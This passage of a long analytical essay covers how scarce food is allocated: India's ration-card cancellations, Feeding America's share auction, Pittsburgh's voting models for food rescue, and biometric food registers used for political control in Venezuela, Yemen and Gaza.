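The national clean-up of ration lists is much larger than Telangana's. States deleted about 22.5 million cards between 2021 and 2025. In June 2026, the food minister said that his ministry had identified 85.1 million potentially ineligible people and that states had acted on 22.1 million of those cases (Deccan Herald's *Scope for nearly 3 crore new ration cards*). Many deletions must be correct, since people die, move away and register twice, but the totals alone don't show how many.

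Later figures show how loosely officials use the word "ineligible". पांडेय (2026) reports in *फर्जीवाड़े पर नकेल*, a Hindi newspaper article, that the ministry found 24.4 million people ineligible after comparing ration lists with tax, company and vehicle records. Of these, 5.6 million paid income tax and only about 208,000 owned cars. The largest group, 15.8 million people or 65% of the total, had not collected their rations for months.

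Failure to collect rations is weak evidence that a person no longer needs them. The person may have died or grown richer, but may also have migrated for work, quarrelled with the dealer or given up after several failed scans. In the last case, the system treats an absence it caused as a reason to remove the person.

The government nevertheless decided to disable these 15.8 million entitlements from October 2026 and give people three months to prove that they were genuine through e-KYC, an electronic identity check, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October*. Rajendran Narayanan, an academic at Azim Premji University, objects that this shifts the burden of proof from the state to the citizen. He would have village committees find out why people had stopped collecting their rations. His proposal is much closer than the government's plan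 to what the Supreme Court told Telangana in 2022.

The predicted savings have the same weakness. The newspaper report assumes savings of 2,400 rupees a year for each of the 24.4 million people, or almost 59 billion rupees in total. About 38 billion of that is for people who weren't collecting rations. Removing them saves money only if their grain was leaving the warehouses anyway, which would mean someone else was taking it.

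An even more basic fault in the reported savings is that a wrongful cancellation adds as much to them as a correct one. In the first row of the table for a million families, 26% of the removals are mistakes. If all the families get equal rations, 26% of the reported savings would be food taken from people with a legal right to it, and the accounts would record it as money saved by preventing fraud.

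Planners could set a threshold for cancelling ration cards the same way they would for a famine alarm, by weighing the harm of each kind of error. If hunger is nine times as bad as a wasted ration, officials should be at least 90% sure before they cancel a card. Any suspicion is enough if hunger is given no weight. Officials can end up ignoring hunger without disliking poor people. Telangana's presentation of Samagra Vedika to the World Bank started with the financial benefits and, according to Amnesty, mentioned false accusations of fraud only much later. Posidex's website promises state governments savings of "a few hundred crores" a year, which is several billion rupees. A vendor can show a client those savings in a spreadsheet, but hungry families are included only if someone looks for them.

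Other official measures also leave these families out. The food minister says that 98.5% of free grain is now authenticated through Aadhaar and electronic machines. But if 1,000 people come to a shop, 900 pass the fingerprint check and 100 go home with nothing, 100% of the grain handed out is still authenticated. The government's study of ineligible recipients surveyed 51,303 households, all already receiving grain. It can show that Haryana has few ineligible households, but not whether the state got there by removing eligible ones. Haryana deleted 1.34 million cards in 2025 alone.

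Ministers have told the Parliament of India that e-KYC "does not lead to any marginalization". In a separate answer to parliament, the Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food & Public Distribution said it has no data on cards cancelled because of e-KYC. Without that data, the ministry can't know whether the first claim is true. About 9% of people hadn't completed the check by the end of July 2026, which would be over 70 million people on a list of 786 million.

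A state could estimate its share of wrongful cancellations at little cost by drawing 1,000 cancelled cards at random and sending someone to each address. If 7.5% of the cancellations were wrong, as in Telangana's partial review, the estimate would probably be accurate to within two percentage points. Where a family had moved or died, the state would need a neighbour's account or a death record. A government that can interview 51,303 households to identify ineligible recipients can afford to visit another 1,000 to find eligible people who lost their rations.

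## Markets, votes and queues in American food banks

Until 2005, Feeding America, the largest organisation tackling hunger in the United States, used a formula to divide donated truckloads of food among its 200 or so regional food banks. These are usually warehouses that supply local pantries and soup kitchens. Feeding America knew roughly how many poor people lived near each one, but not what each food bank already had in stock.

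### Why the formula sent potatoes to Idaho

*How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017), by an economist who helped design the formula's replacement, explains how the formula worked. Each food bank had a "Goal Factor", which was roughly the number of poor people in its area compared with the national average. Feeding America offered each new load to the food bank that had received the least relative to its Goal Factor. The food bank had four to six hours to answer. If it refused, the load still counted as food received, because donors wanted their warehouses cleared and Feeding America didn't want to encourage refusals.

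The formula worked as designed, in that a food bank with a 1% higher Goal Factor received 1.01% more food by weight. But it counted a pound of crisps the same as a pound of peanut butter, and it covered only about a quarter of the food that food banks handled. The rest came directly from local shops and manufacturers, and Feeding America knew little about it. Suppose two food banks each get 10 pounds per client from Feeding America, but one gets another 30 from local donors and the other gets 5. The formula counts them as equal, even though one has 40 pounds per client and the other has 15.

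In the best-known example of poor allocation, Feeding America offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank when the food bank's warehouse was already full of them. Better mathematics wouldn't have helped much, because Feeding America didn't know what food banks already had in stock. Prendergast calculates that it could have designed a somewhat better central system with the data it had, but the results would not have come close to those of letting food banks choose.

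### Bidding with pretend money

Some of the food bank directors who worked on the redesign disliked the idea of a market. "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank," one of them, John Arnold, told Prendergast. Their main worry was that markets favour the strong, and an auction in dollars would indeed have favoured food banks that were good at raising money. The group therefore invented a currency called shares, which can buy nothing except food in the auction. The Choice System, as Feeding America calls it, works like this:

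1. Each food bank started with shares in proportion to its Goal Factor.
2. Feeding America lists the available truckloads online at least two hours before each auction. There are two auctions every weekday.
3. Food banks submit sealed bids. The highest bidder wins the load, pays what it bid and arranges the transport.
4. At midnight Feeding America returns the shares spent that day to all food banks, again in proportion to Goal Factor. If they spent 10,000 shares, a food bank with 1% of the total Goal Factor gets 100, whether or not it bought anything.

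Food banks can save shares for later. Smaller ones can borrow shares without interest or split a truckload with others. Sealed bids stop a large food bank from paying someone to place last-second bids. Bids can go as low as minus 2,000 shares, so a food bank can earn shares by taking something nobody wants.

The old formula still sets each food bank's budget. If it undercounts the poor in some county, the county's food bank gets too few shares, and bidding can't correct that. Bids add information the formula lacked about how useful a particular load would be to a particular warehouse that day. Between 2005 and 2011, a pound of cereal went for as many shares as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Bids for produce were low because many food banks already had more than they could give out before it rotted.

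Food banks with plenty of local donations mostly saved their shares for scarce items such as cereal and pasta, and some never spent them all. This lowered prices for the other food banks. Those that bought mainly cheap food, which Prendergast treats as the "food poor", got 66% more cheap food and 10% more expensive food than under the old system. Arnold became one of the auction's most enthusiastic users.

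*The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022) estimates that moving food between food banks in this way raised its value by 21%, or $115 million a year, and saved another $16 million in transport. Small food banks received 72% more pounds per client than large ones. Donations also rose by more than 100 million pounds. The auction probably caused some of this increase, since Prendergast's (2016) working paper finds that much of it came in the auction's first seven months. But Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in the same period, and disasters also tend to increase donations.

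Altmann, an economist who didn't design the system, reached an even more favourable result in *Choice by Design*. He used winning and losing bids from 2014 to 2017 to simulate the old queue, and estimates that the auction did as much good as a 32.7% increase in the quantity of food and left 87.9% of food banks better off. Letting food banks show how badly they wanted a load accounted for 36% of the gain. Another 48% came from offering many loads at once, so that a food bank could compare the day's food before committing. Under the queue, food banks didn't know when the next offer would come, and they were about three times as willing to accept whatever they were offered.

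Both economists infer the value of food from food banks' bids, so their figures show that food banks got more of what they wanted, but not whether their clients were less hungry. The pantries that hand out the food and the people who eat it don't bid. If a food bank's director misjudges what local families need, the mistaken bids still count as preferences.

A bid is also limited by the bidder's balance. In November 2025, the food bank in Columbia, Missouri, badly needed baby formula because a government shutdown had disrupted the programmes that normally supply it. Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025) followed the food bank's operations chief through a day's bidding. He won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares, but the formula went to a food bank in New York for 40,000, more than the Missouri food bank's entire balance. The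 winning bid showed that the New York food bank wanted the formula very much, but not whether babies there were worse off than babies in Missouri.

### What equal shares cost

A food bank that has won a truckload still has to divide it among local charities, some of which can't handle much. Firouz and colleagues, whose formula appeared earlier, give an example with 5 units of food and two charities. The first charity needs 5 units and can handle all 5, while the second needs 10 but can handle only 3. The first two plans below are theirs, and the third follows from the same limits.

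| Plan | First charity | Second charity | Share of need met | Food wasted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fill the first charity | 5 | 0 | 100% and 0% | 0 |
| Fill the second to capacity | 2 | 3 | 40% and 30% | 0 |
| Equal shares of need | 1.5 | 3 | 30% and 30% | 0.5 |

Moving from the first plan to the second removes most of the inequality without wasting any food. Moving from the second plan to perfect equality wastes 10% of the supply. A planner concerned only with waste would have no reason to prefer the second plan, so adding even a small penalty for inequality helps a lot.

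Equal shares are wasteful in this example because the second charity is short of capacity, which, according to Firouz and colleagues, depends mainly on the number of volunteers. If the charity could handle another third of a unit, the food bank could meet 33% of the need at both places and waste nothing. But in tests with Feeding America data, the researchers found that society should reduce poverty first, because extra capacity reliably reduces the waste from equal shares only after poverty has fallen.

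### Pittsburgh's voting models

The staff of 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, worried about a similar trade-off involving driving distance. When a shop or caterer has surplus food, a dispatcher chooses a pantry, shelter or other organisation to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. Donors are often in richer areas, so choosing the nearest recipient saves petrol but can neglect poorer neighbourhoods. On busy days each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place. Dispatchers tended to pick convenient organisations or ones they remembered from recent deliveries, and 20% of recipients received 70% of the donations.

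For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping the people involved design an alternative. They adapted a method from *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which had first applied it to dilemmas for self-driving cars. The 23 participants, counting one couple as a single participant, were three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors.

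Each participant chose which recipient should get a donation in 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary organisations. The organisations differed in travel time, local poverty and income, access to fresh food, number of clients and how much they had received recently. A program used these choices to estimate how much weight the participant gave to each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and 15 later compared their rules with the model the program had learned. Ten preferred the model and five preferred their own rules.

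The model learned from a person's choices between pairs sometimes gave different answers from the rules that person wrote. One staff member's choices emphasised travel time, because they reminded her of real deliveries, while her written rules favoured poor areas. She kept the learned model because she found it more practical. A shelter manager kept his written rules because he thought policy should come from principles, even though they matched only 76% of his later choices, compared with 90% for the learned model. It's hard to say which model represents what either person really values, and the choice of method can affect who gets food.

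For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible recipients. The system combines the rankings with the *Borda rule*, which gives a recipient more points the higher it ranks. With three recipients, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. On average, the participants also gave the charity's staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Each group's share is divided among its members, so each staff member gets about 15 votes out of 100 and each recipient organisation gets three.

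A hypothetical delivery shows how much these weights matter. The first pantry is close to the donor in a well-off area, the second is further away in a somewhat poorer area, and the third is remote and very poor. In this example, everyone in a group votes the same way.

| | Near pantry | Middle pantry | Remote pantry |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Staff ranking | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Recipients' ranking | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
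| Volunteers' ranking | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Donors' ranking | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Points with the agreed weights | 92 | **119** | 89 |
| Points with one vote per participant | 6 | 29 | **34** |

The food goes to the middle pantry with the agreed weights and to the remote one with one vote each. If only first choices counted, the staff's 46% of the vote would send it to the near pantry. The staff know the whole operation and have to make it work, which are decent reasons to trust them, and nearly all the participants wanted them to have the most votes. But this gives the charity that runs the system by far the largest say in it.

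Pantry clients, the people who eat the food, had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that pantry staff spoke for them because clients usually don't know how donations reach a pantry and 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. All but one of the participants were white, and survey respondents had an average household income of $65,700. The researchers said they would look for ways to include clients and recruit more minority participants.

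To test the voting system, they ran it on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had already placed in 2018.

| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inequality between recipients (0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations to the least-served half | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

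Food went to poorer places and also travelled less far. Both could improve at once because the dispatchers had not been balancing need against distance as well as they could. They were busy and relied on memory, so they sometimes overlooked a poorer pantry that was quicker to reach. Their choices reached poor areas about as often as picking recipients at random would have.

However, the inequality figure counts organisations rather than people. One participating after-school programme served 20 clients a month and one pantry served 500. A carload of about 60 meals provides three meals per client at the programme and about an eighth of a meal per client at the pantry, but both deliveries count the same in the measure. The simulation also assumed that deliveries would go through as planned. It checked opening hours and types of food, but a real pantry may still refuse a delivery, and volunteers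 may not want to make the drive.

The researchers built the system into 412 Food Rescue's software and let participants try it on a researcher's laptop. A dispatcher made the final choice from the top twelve recommendations. The results come from these sessions and the simulation, and it is unclear whether the models were ever used to vote on live deliveries. The idea has had some influence on other research. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests the same voting rule for AI systems assembled from parts that different groups contribute, but does not put collective control into practice.

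### The fastest pantry wins

Recipients who can claim food for themselves don't need a dispatcher. Benadè and Alptekinoglu (2023), in *Achieving Rawlsian Justice in Food Rescue*, studied a national platform that announces each donation to the organisations able to collect it and gives it to the first one that replies. One advantage over central planning is that a pantry that claims 50 trays of lasagne presumably wants them and has somewhere to put them. The platform also doesn't need to know how many clients a pantry has, which some pantries prefer to keep private, for example if they serve undocumented immigrants.

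In a three-year sample from several Florida counties, 5% of recipients received 50% of the donations and 82% of the food by weight. Large organisations can have enough staff for someone to watch for messages. At a pantry that two volunteers open on Saturdays, a message sent on Tuesday may go unread until the food has gone. The rule is supposed to select the recipients who want the food most, but it also favours those able to answer quickly, and the pantries with the fewest staff may well serve people with the fewest alternatives.

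The proposed solution is to notify slower recipients first, using a *priority list*. In the researchers' model, a recipient's chance of winning equals its response rate divided by the sum of all recipients' response rates. The table gives one of their examples in hours, with head starts calculated from their general formula.

| Average time to respond | Chance if all hear at once | Head start over the fastest | Chance with the list |
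|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 hours | 17% | 92 minutes | 33% |
| 3 hours | 33% | 27 minutes | 33% |
| 2 hours | 50% | none | 33% |

However, the average wait before someone claims the food doubles in this example, from one hour to two, which matters for hot meals but hardly at all for tins. Benadè and Alptekinoglu also designed a simpler version with only two waves of messages. In simulations based on the Florida data, the best-off 20% of recipients received 75% of donations under the existing rule. Under the two-wave list, they received 30%, and every recipient got something.

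The platform chose to help the worst-off recipient as much as possible, and the lists can measure that by number of donations, by weight or by share of demand. But the platform can't verify from the lists that a pantry that replies slowly is needy, and a well-staffed organisation might learn to reply slowly to move up the list. Benadè and Alptekinoglu note that recipients may not be able to tell that the platform is using a list, which they see as an advantage because it causes little disruption. But a pantry that keeps losing food to others might then never learn why, so the platform should publish the rule.

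During the COVID-19 pandemic, many American food banks dropped their eligibility checks and served whoever came first, often at drive-through sites. In April 2020, a line in San Antonio had 10,000 cars and was more than six miles long. Wetter, Hodge and Carey (2021), in *Ethical Allocation of Scarce Food Resources During Public Health Emergencies*, object that such queues exclude people who have no car, are too ill to wait or have an infant to look after. Some sites also limited the number of boxes per vehicle, even when several families had come in one car.

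They don't measure how many of the hungriest people missed out. The food banks had good reasons to work fast, and dropping the checks must have helped some families. But several of the proposals would barely slow a queue down. A food bank could set aside food and separate hours for people who can't wait in line, write down in advance whom it will serve first in a shortage, and take the phone numbers of people it turns away so that it can serve them first next time. Those phone numbers would also give it a record of who went without, which a queue normally doesn't provide.

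### Would any of this work in a famine?

Prendergast says the auction succeeded mainly because food banks take part for years and more than a million pounds of food arrive every day. A food bank that loses a load can save its shares and try again tomorrow, but a starving family can't save its shares for next month. An auction would also reveal less where food banks are short of everything, because they are less particular about what they get. Much of its value in America comes from revealing which food banks have too many potatoes and which have too little cereal. Budgets would matter more in a general shortage, and they would depend on estimates of need that are often missing in a war.

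A market could still have a limited place in an emergency, once everyone has a minimum ration. Feeding America auctions only a small part of the food in its network, and Prendergast argues in a working paper that this is enough to correct imbalances in much of the rest. An aid agency could similarly guarantee the ration by rule and let its local offices bid for extra trucks or special foods, since they know things about these needs that headquarters doesn't.

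Voting has a different weakness, which is that a remote settlement can be outvoted. Suppose that in the warehouse example, all 1,000 people rank their own town first and everyone outside settlement C ranks it last. If the people of C rank B second, A and B get 1,300 Borda points each and C gets 400. The Pittsburgh models gave some protection against this because they factored in how long a recipient had gone without a donation, but in a famine a place can't wait several rounds for its turn. Voters could reasonably decide how to share the food left after everyone gets a minimum ration, but the minimum shouldn't depend on their goodwill. A year of workshops would also have to take place before the emergency, with people who expect to need the food.

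First come, first served is the easiest method to set up in a famine, but it is probably the worst one to rely on because hunger slows people down. Giving the weakest people a head start helps only if they can reach the distribution point.

All three methods also assume that the organisation collecting the food will pass it on. If a Pittsburgh pantry didn't, its clients could usually go to another, and 412 Food Rescue could stop delivering there. But an armed group that controls the only road to a settlement can take over the settlement's bidding account, choose who votes on the settlement's behalf, or put its own fighters at the front of the queue. Residents may have no other source of food.

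## Food registries as instruments of political control

An armed group that controls the list of people who may receive food can remove its opponents from the list or use it to find them, even if it doesn't give its own fighters priority. The families whom Indian officials wrongly cut off were mostly victims of error, but whoever controls a register can also exclude people deliberately.

### What a food register holds

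A digital food register usually lists the members of each household, their identity and phone numbers, where they live and what aid they have received. Many registers also hold photographs, fingerprints or iris scans. In Azraq, a camp for Syrian refugees in Jordan, shoppers pay for groceries by looking into a scanner. Software checks the iris against a UN database and takes the money from a digital aid account. One refugee complained that the scanner often needs two or three tries, according to Context's *In Jordan, refugees scan irises to collect aid. But is it ethical?*

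Agencies have good reason to want such registers. People flee more than once and clerks spell their names differently, so one family can end up on a list twice while another is left off. The World Food Programme's (WFP) Enterprise Deduplication Service searches for duplicates by comparing names and photographs, and will later compare fingerprints too. It flags pairs of records that seem to describe the same person, and a staff member decides what to do. WFP's *Every meal counts* reports that this work took weeks by hand and now takes hours.

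The human check is important because a register of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is about two trillion for two million people. If the software wrongly matched one in a billion pairs of strangers, it would flag about 2,000 false duplicates.

WFP reports savings from three of its registration tools.

| Tool | What it does | Savings WFP reports |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise Deduplication Service | Flags possible duplicate records | $431,000 in six months in Mali; at least $4.7 million projected for 2026 |
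| People Portal | Lets people register themselves online | $9.4 million in Gaza; up to $115 million a year projected |
| Building Blocks | Shows agencies what aid each person has already had, using a shared blockchain ledger | $288 million since 2022 |

These figures come from WFP, which publishes the totals without its calculations. It says the People Portal registered 2,015,000 people in Gaza in 2025 and cut the cost of registration from $12 to $0.50 per household. Saving $9.4 million at $11.50 per household would take about 820,000 registrations, which seems high for two million people. Some families may have registered more than once, or the total may include other savings. The projected saving of $115 million would require ten million household registrations a year.

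More than $270 million of the Building Blocks savings came from Ukraine, the World Food Programme says, which is about 94% of the total. Some agencies there had assumed at first that they would collect biometrics to stop people claiming twice. Many dropped the idea after Ukraine's government objected, backed by a data protection law that it enforces, as Human Rights Watch (2023) found. So by far the largest saving WFP reports comes from a country where many agencies managed without fingerprints. (Most Ukrainians have official identity numbers, though, and a family fleeing its village in Mali may not.)

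### Three kinds of harm

Software that detects duplicate faces in a food register can also check every face against a list of wanted people. Whoever controls the register can therefore do harm in three ways, each of which takes different evidence to show.

*Deliberate exclusion* means refusing people food because of who they are or whom they support. *Deterrence* means that people stay away because they fear being watched, without any official refusing them. *Disclosure to a party to the conflict* gives an army or armed group data it can use to detain or attack people, including those who received their full ration.

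An agency can also exclude people who fear the register even if it doesn't intend to punish them. Biometric Update reports that about 400 refugee families in one camp declined to have their biometrics checked again. The UN refugee agency then treated their registrations as inactive, so they lost their food and cooking fuel. The agency found no grounds for treating them differently from everyone else. The rule is consistent, but a family's consent to the checks means little if it loses its food by refusing.

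### Venezuela's fatherland card

Venezuela's government introduced the *carnet de la patria*, or fatherland card, in 2017, during severe food shortages. The card carries a code linked to a database, and people used it to obtain state benefits, the best known being a box of subsidised food called a CLAP, after the local committees that distribute it. The government presented the card as a way to get help directly to families.

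*How ZTE helps Venezuela create China-style social control* (2018), by the Reuters journalist Angus Berwick, describes the database using screenshots and interviews with people who worked on the system. The database recorded family details, income, property, medical history and benefits received, which could help a programme find poor families. It also recorded party membership, social media use and whether a person had voted, which a programme with only that aim would not need.

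During the presidential election of May 2018, government supporters ran stands near polling stations where voters could scan their cards, and President Nicolás Maduro had suggested that those who did might receive a prize. People who worked on the system told Reuters that it could record whether someone had voted but not for whom. Some voters believed the government would know anyway, and that belief could be enough to put pressure on families who relied on the food box.

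The UN human rights office reported in 2019 that local branches of the governing party, rather than state institutions, managed the lists of recipients. Interviewees said that branch members monitored their political activity. The office concluded that the authorities were using social programmes to discriminate on political grounds and control people. This is good evidence that officials tied food to loyalty, but it doesn't show how many families lost their boxes. The government claimed to reach about six million households, which must have included many that opposed it. Perhaps the threat of removal influenced people more than actual removals did, since families who feared losing their boxes had a reason to attend rallies.

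An earlier Venezuelan list gives a better idea of how much harm such lists can do, though it affected jobs rather than food. In 2004 the government of Hugo Chávez circulated the names of several million people who had signed petitions to remove him, using a searchable file rather than AI. In *The Price of Political Opposition* (2011), Chang-Tai Hsieh, Edward Miguel and colleagues matched the names to household surveys and found that after the list came out, the signers' earnings fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

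The fatherland card automated record-keeping, which made it easier to watch a large population. But the reported pressure came from neighbours and party workers, and I know of no public evidence that software removed families from the food lists by itself.

### Who should hold Yemen's fingerprints?

In Yemen, WFP wanted a biometric register because it suspected the local authorities of abusing the existing lists. The Houthi movement controlled the capital, Sana'a, and most of the north. In December 2018 WFP said that many people in Sana'a had not received the rations they were due, that local officials had falsified records, and that its monitors had photographed trucks taking food away from distribution centres.

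WFP proposed checking recipients by fingerprint, face or iris, but by June 2019 it still had no agreement. That month its director, David Beasley, told the UN Security Council that WFP was providing aid for 10 million people but couldn't be sure they were the ones most in need. Biometric Update reported that he threatened to suspend aid in phases, citing the diversion of aid and limits on WFP's independence. Houthi leaders said their objection was about who would control the data.

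Each side had a point. People whose allies profited from stolen food had an obvious motive to resist checks. But the Houthis were also at war with a Saudi-led coalition that had American support, and a register of millions of people in their territory would have had military value. Four months earlier, WFP had announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data company that works with armies and intelligence agencies. WFP's *Palantir and WFP partner to help transform global humanitarian delivery* describes the aim as bringing the agency's operational data together to cut costs. WFP told critics that it wouldn't share recipients' personal data with the company, but a party to the war might understandably not have relied on that.

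WFP suspended general food aid in Sana'a that month, which affected about 850,000 people, but continued to feed malnourished children, pregnant women and new mothers. The two sides reached an agreement in August and distributions resumed. The dispute over who should get food in the north continued. In December 2023 WFP paused general distributions across Houthi areas, saying it lacked money and had no agreement on a smaller programme.

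Almost none of this was automated, because the dispute was over whether to build the system at all. The alleged theft involved trucks and false records, and people at WFP decided to suspend food aid as leverage. WFP had a far better reason than the thieves for withholding food, but the suspension still harmed families who had stolen nothing.

The proposed checks would also have solved only part of the problem, because a fingerprint can't show whether a registered family needs food more than a family that local officials left off the list. If those officials had kept choosing the recipients, they could have registered their supporters, who would all have passed the checks.

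### Screening at Gaza's food sites

The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation (GHF), a private American organisation backed by Israel, opened its first food site in Gaza in May 2025, after Israel had blocked all food from entering for two and a half months. Israel said that Hamas was stealing aid delivered through the UN's system and wanted GHF to replace it. (An analysis by the American aid agency USAID, which Reuters reported that July, found no evidence of massive theft by Hamas.)

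The plan that the UN condemned that month included face recognition. According to Biometric Update, people would collect food from four to ten centres in the south after a face scan, and no supplier had been named. A UNICEF spokesman said that the plan seemed designed to use control over essentials as "a pressure tactic". Dawn's *Palestinians storm aid centres despite concerns over checks* reports that Israeli officials described the chance to screen out anyone connected with Hamas as an advantage of the new system. But Global Voices' *A new aid regime for Gaza* (2025) notes that GHF's own planning document promised "no eligibility requirements", a promise that enforcing the screening would have broken.

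The most detailed account of what happened next comes from two American contractors who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press for *U.S. contractors say their colleagues are firing live ammo* (2025). Both said American analysts and Israeli soldiers watched live footage of the sites together in a control room on the Israeli side of the border. One said some cameras had facial recognition software, which displayed the name and age of any person of interest already in the system. He also said staff had orders to photograph anyone who looked "out of place", and that these photographs went into the database.

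The companies and officials involved reject this. Safe Reach Solutions, which ran the sites' logistics for GHF, said it had never used biometrics and that claims of intelligence gathering were false. An Israeli security official said the army had not developed or operated any screening system within the sites. Associated Press' *Organization denies AP report that US contractors at its Gaza food distribution* reports that GHF called the news agency's story "categorically false" and described its main source as a disgruntled contractor dismissed for misconduct. The parts of GHF's reply quoted in that article address gunfire, not cameras.

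The agency's journalists saw video streams labelled "analytics" and an internal company report about giving staff photographs of persons of interest. They couldn't verify that the cameras recognised faces. I think contractors probably photographed people they found suspicious and shared the pictures, but I'm less certain that software identified them. The Israeli denial wouldn't cover a contractor's software or a control room outside the sites.

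Nobody has publicly shown that a face match stopped someone from receiving a food box, and systematic checks seem unlikely given how the sites worked. Human Rights Watch (2025) analysed announcements of 105 distributions and found that 54 had windows of under 20 minutes and that GHF declared 20 finished before their scheduled start. Anthony Aguilar, a former contractor, called distribution inside the sites a "free-for-all", which often left the weakest people with nothing.

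Ordinary force did far more than registration to determine who ate in Gaza. Five witnesses told Human Rights Watch that Israeli forces used live fire to control people's movement to the food distribution sites. Israel's army said it fired only warning shots and denied deliberately shooting at innocent civilians. By early July 2025, Gaza's health ministry and witnesses were reporting several hundred deaths around the sites. The amount of food was also a political decision, and a low enough limit leaves people hungry even without a register. In May, Global Voices cited reports that Israel's plan would admit only 60 aid trucks a day, compared with 600 during the ceasefire earlier that year.

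### Fear of the camera

There is better evidence that people were deterred from collecting food than that automated systems excluded them. Al-Mughrabi (2025) reported for Reuters that Hamas warned people about biometric screening before the first site opened, and that the warnings kept many away. "I am hungry and my children are hungry, I am afraid," a 55-year-old man told reporters. He explained that people said the company belonged to Israel and that Hamas had said not to go. Hamas had an interest in GHF failing, so its warning was also a form of pressure.

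Within a day, thousands of people came anyway. People will stay away only while the harm they fear outweighs their need for food, and that need grows with every missed meal. A rumour about cameras can deter them as well as a working system can, because they act on the harm they expect. Fear will probably deter some people, such as a teacher whose salary came from the Hamas-run government, more than others. Because nobody turns these people away at the gate, a register of refusals would not include them.

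In August 2025 GHF began to let families reserve food boxes online. Its director, John Acree, said other aid organisations guaranteed access in the same way (Allen, 2025, *US-Led Gaza Humanitarian Group Launches New System*). This was a fair response to the crush, since a reservation helps people who can't outrun a crowd. But the pilot required an account with personal details and photo ID. Southey (2025) argues in *The Cost of Aid* that this created two tiers, because people who withheld their data had less assured access to food. The requirement would have been much less worrying if the organisation collecting the data had no ties to a party to the war.

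GHF closed in November 2025, after the October ceasefire, but plans to vet people continued. Israel wanted its internal security agency to approve everyone who entered new housing compounds for about 25,000 people each, mainly by checking whether they or their relatives had ties to Hamas. Responsible Statecraft's *In new peace, US firms will help Israel spy*, which republished this reporting from +972 Magazine, notes that hundreds of thousands of people have such ties through public jobs in health care, education or policing. *Board of Peace to soon begin managing humanitarian shelter centers in Gaza* (Khalil, 2026) cites a 30 June 2026 report in an Israeli newspaper, based on unnamed sources, that the first shelter area would be for civilians, "especially those who have no ties to Hamas". These plans cover housing and services, and it is unclear whether they are connected to new aid points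 that contractors are reportedly staffing, according to Responsible Statecraft.

### Where the data can end up

The claim that aid data in Gaza has reached an army rests mainly on the contractors' account of the shared control room. Southey argues that if data from food sites fed Israel's targeting systems, civilians could die because of information they gave to get food. One of these systems, Lavender, reportedly marked 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Israel's army has described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Nobody has publicly shown that a food record contributed to a strike.

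Palantir's role is similarly uncertain. A company representative was on the seating chart of the American coordination centre that opened in southern Israel after the ceasefire. According to IMEMC, three diplomatic sources told Drop Site News that Palantir was providing the technology to track the delivery and distribution of aid. Tracking aid is different from ranking families, and none of these reports shows the company's software choosing who eats. Palantir didn't respond to +972's request for comment.

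The one confirmed leak came from WFP. On 14 May 2026 intruders got into its self-registration system for Gaza and reached names, identity numbers, phone numbers and neighbourhoods. WFP said the breach exposed about 600,000 households, which would be most of Gaza's population at three people per household. Antoniuk's *UN food agency investigates breach exposing data of Gaza aid recipients* reports that the agency shut the platform down and hasn't said who was responsible. It isn't clear whether anyone leaked the data further, so it may or may not have reached a party to the conflict. *The World Food Programme Must Ensure the Protection of the Palestinian Data* (2026), by the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, demands transparency and accountability.

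WFP built this register to feed people faster, and it probably did, but the register also put the names and locations of most of a population at war in one place. A $2.45 billion recovery plan for Gaza may produce more such data because it includes a digital transformation. Macdonald (2026), in *Gaza’s digital transformation part of $2.45B recovery plan*, notes that earlier reports had described a need for digital ID and digital wallets there.

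### When better accuracy makes things worse

A more accurate register helps hungry people only if its owner wants to feed them. Suppose an authority distributes food among 1,000 equally hungry households and wants to starve only the 200 that support the opposition. A crude list built on gossip identifies 60% of the opposition households and wrongly marks 10% of the others. A register linked to party and voting records identifies 95% and wrongly marks 1%.

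| | Crude list | Accurate register |
|---|---:|---:|
| Opposition households refused food | 120 | 190 |
| Other households refused by mistake | 80 | 8 |
| Total refused | 200 | 198 |
| Exclusion error under the authority's criteria | 10% | 1% |
| Inclusion error under the authority's criteria | 10% | 1.2% |
| Exclusion error if every hungry household is eligible | 20% | 19.8% |

An auditor who accepted the authority's criteria would report that the new register had cut exclusion errors by nine-tenths. Yet almost as many households go hungry as before, and 70 more of them are from the opposition. Under the crude list, 80 opposition households received food by mistake. Another 80 loyal households lost food by mistake, and their complaints might have pressured the authority to stop withholding food, but the accurate register removes most of that pressure.

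An optimiser has the same problem. In the warehouse example, settlement C received nothing under some plans because half the food sent there was lost on the road. An authority that gives C a welfare weight of zero will send it nothing while anyone else can use the food. If the weight is negative, the program will leave food in the warehouse rather than send any to C, even if none would be lost on the way. The program would be working correctly in both cases, and a better forecast of hunger in C would only help the authority check that its plan was succeeding.

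Officials can use an allocation system to deny people food for political reasons even if nothing in its code serves that purpose. A party official could delete names from the list before it reaches a matching program or a planning tool such as Optimus, and the supplier could still truthfully say that its product only compares records or plans deliveries.

An agency working under a hostile authority might therefore do better to collect less data and accept more duplicates. WFP's pilot in Mali saved $431,000 in six months by removing duplicates, but losing a similar sum could be well worth it where a list could lead soldiers to people's homes.

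## Language models asked to divide scarce goods

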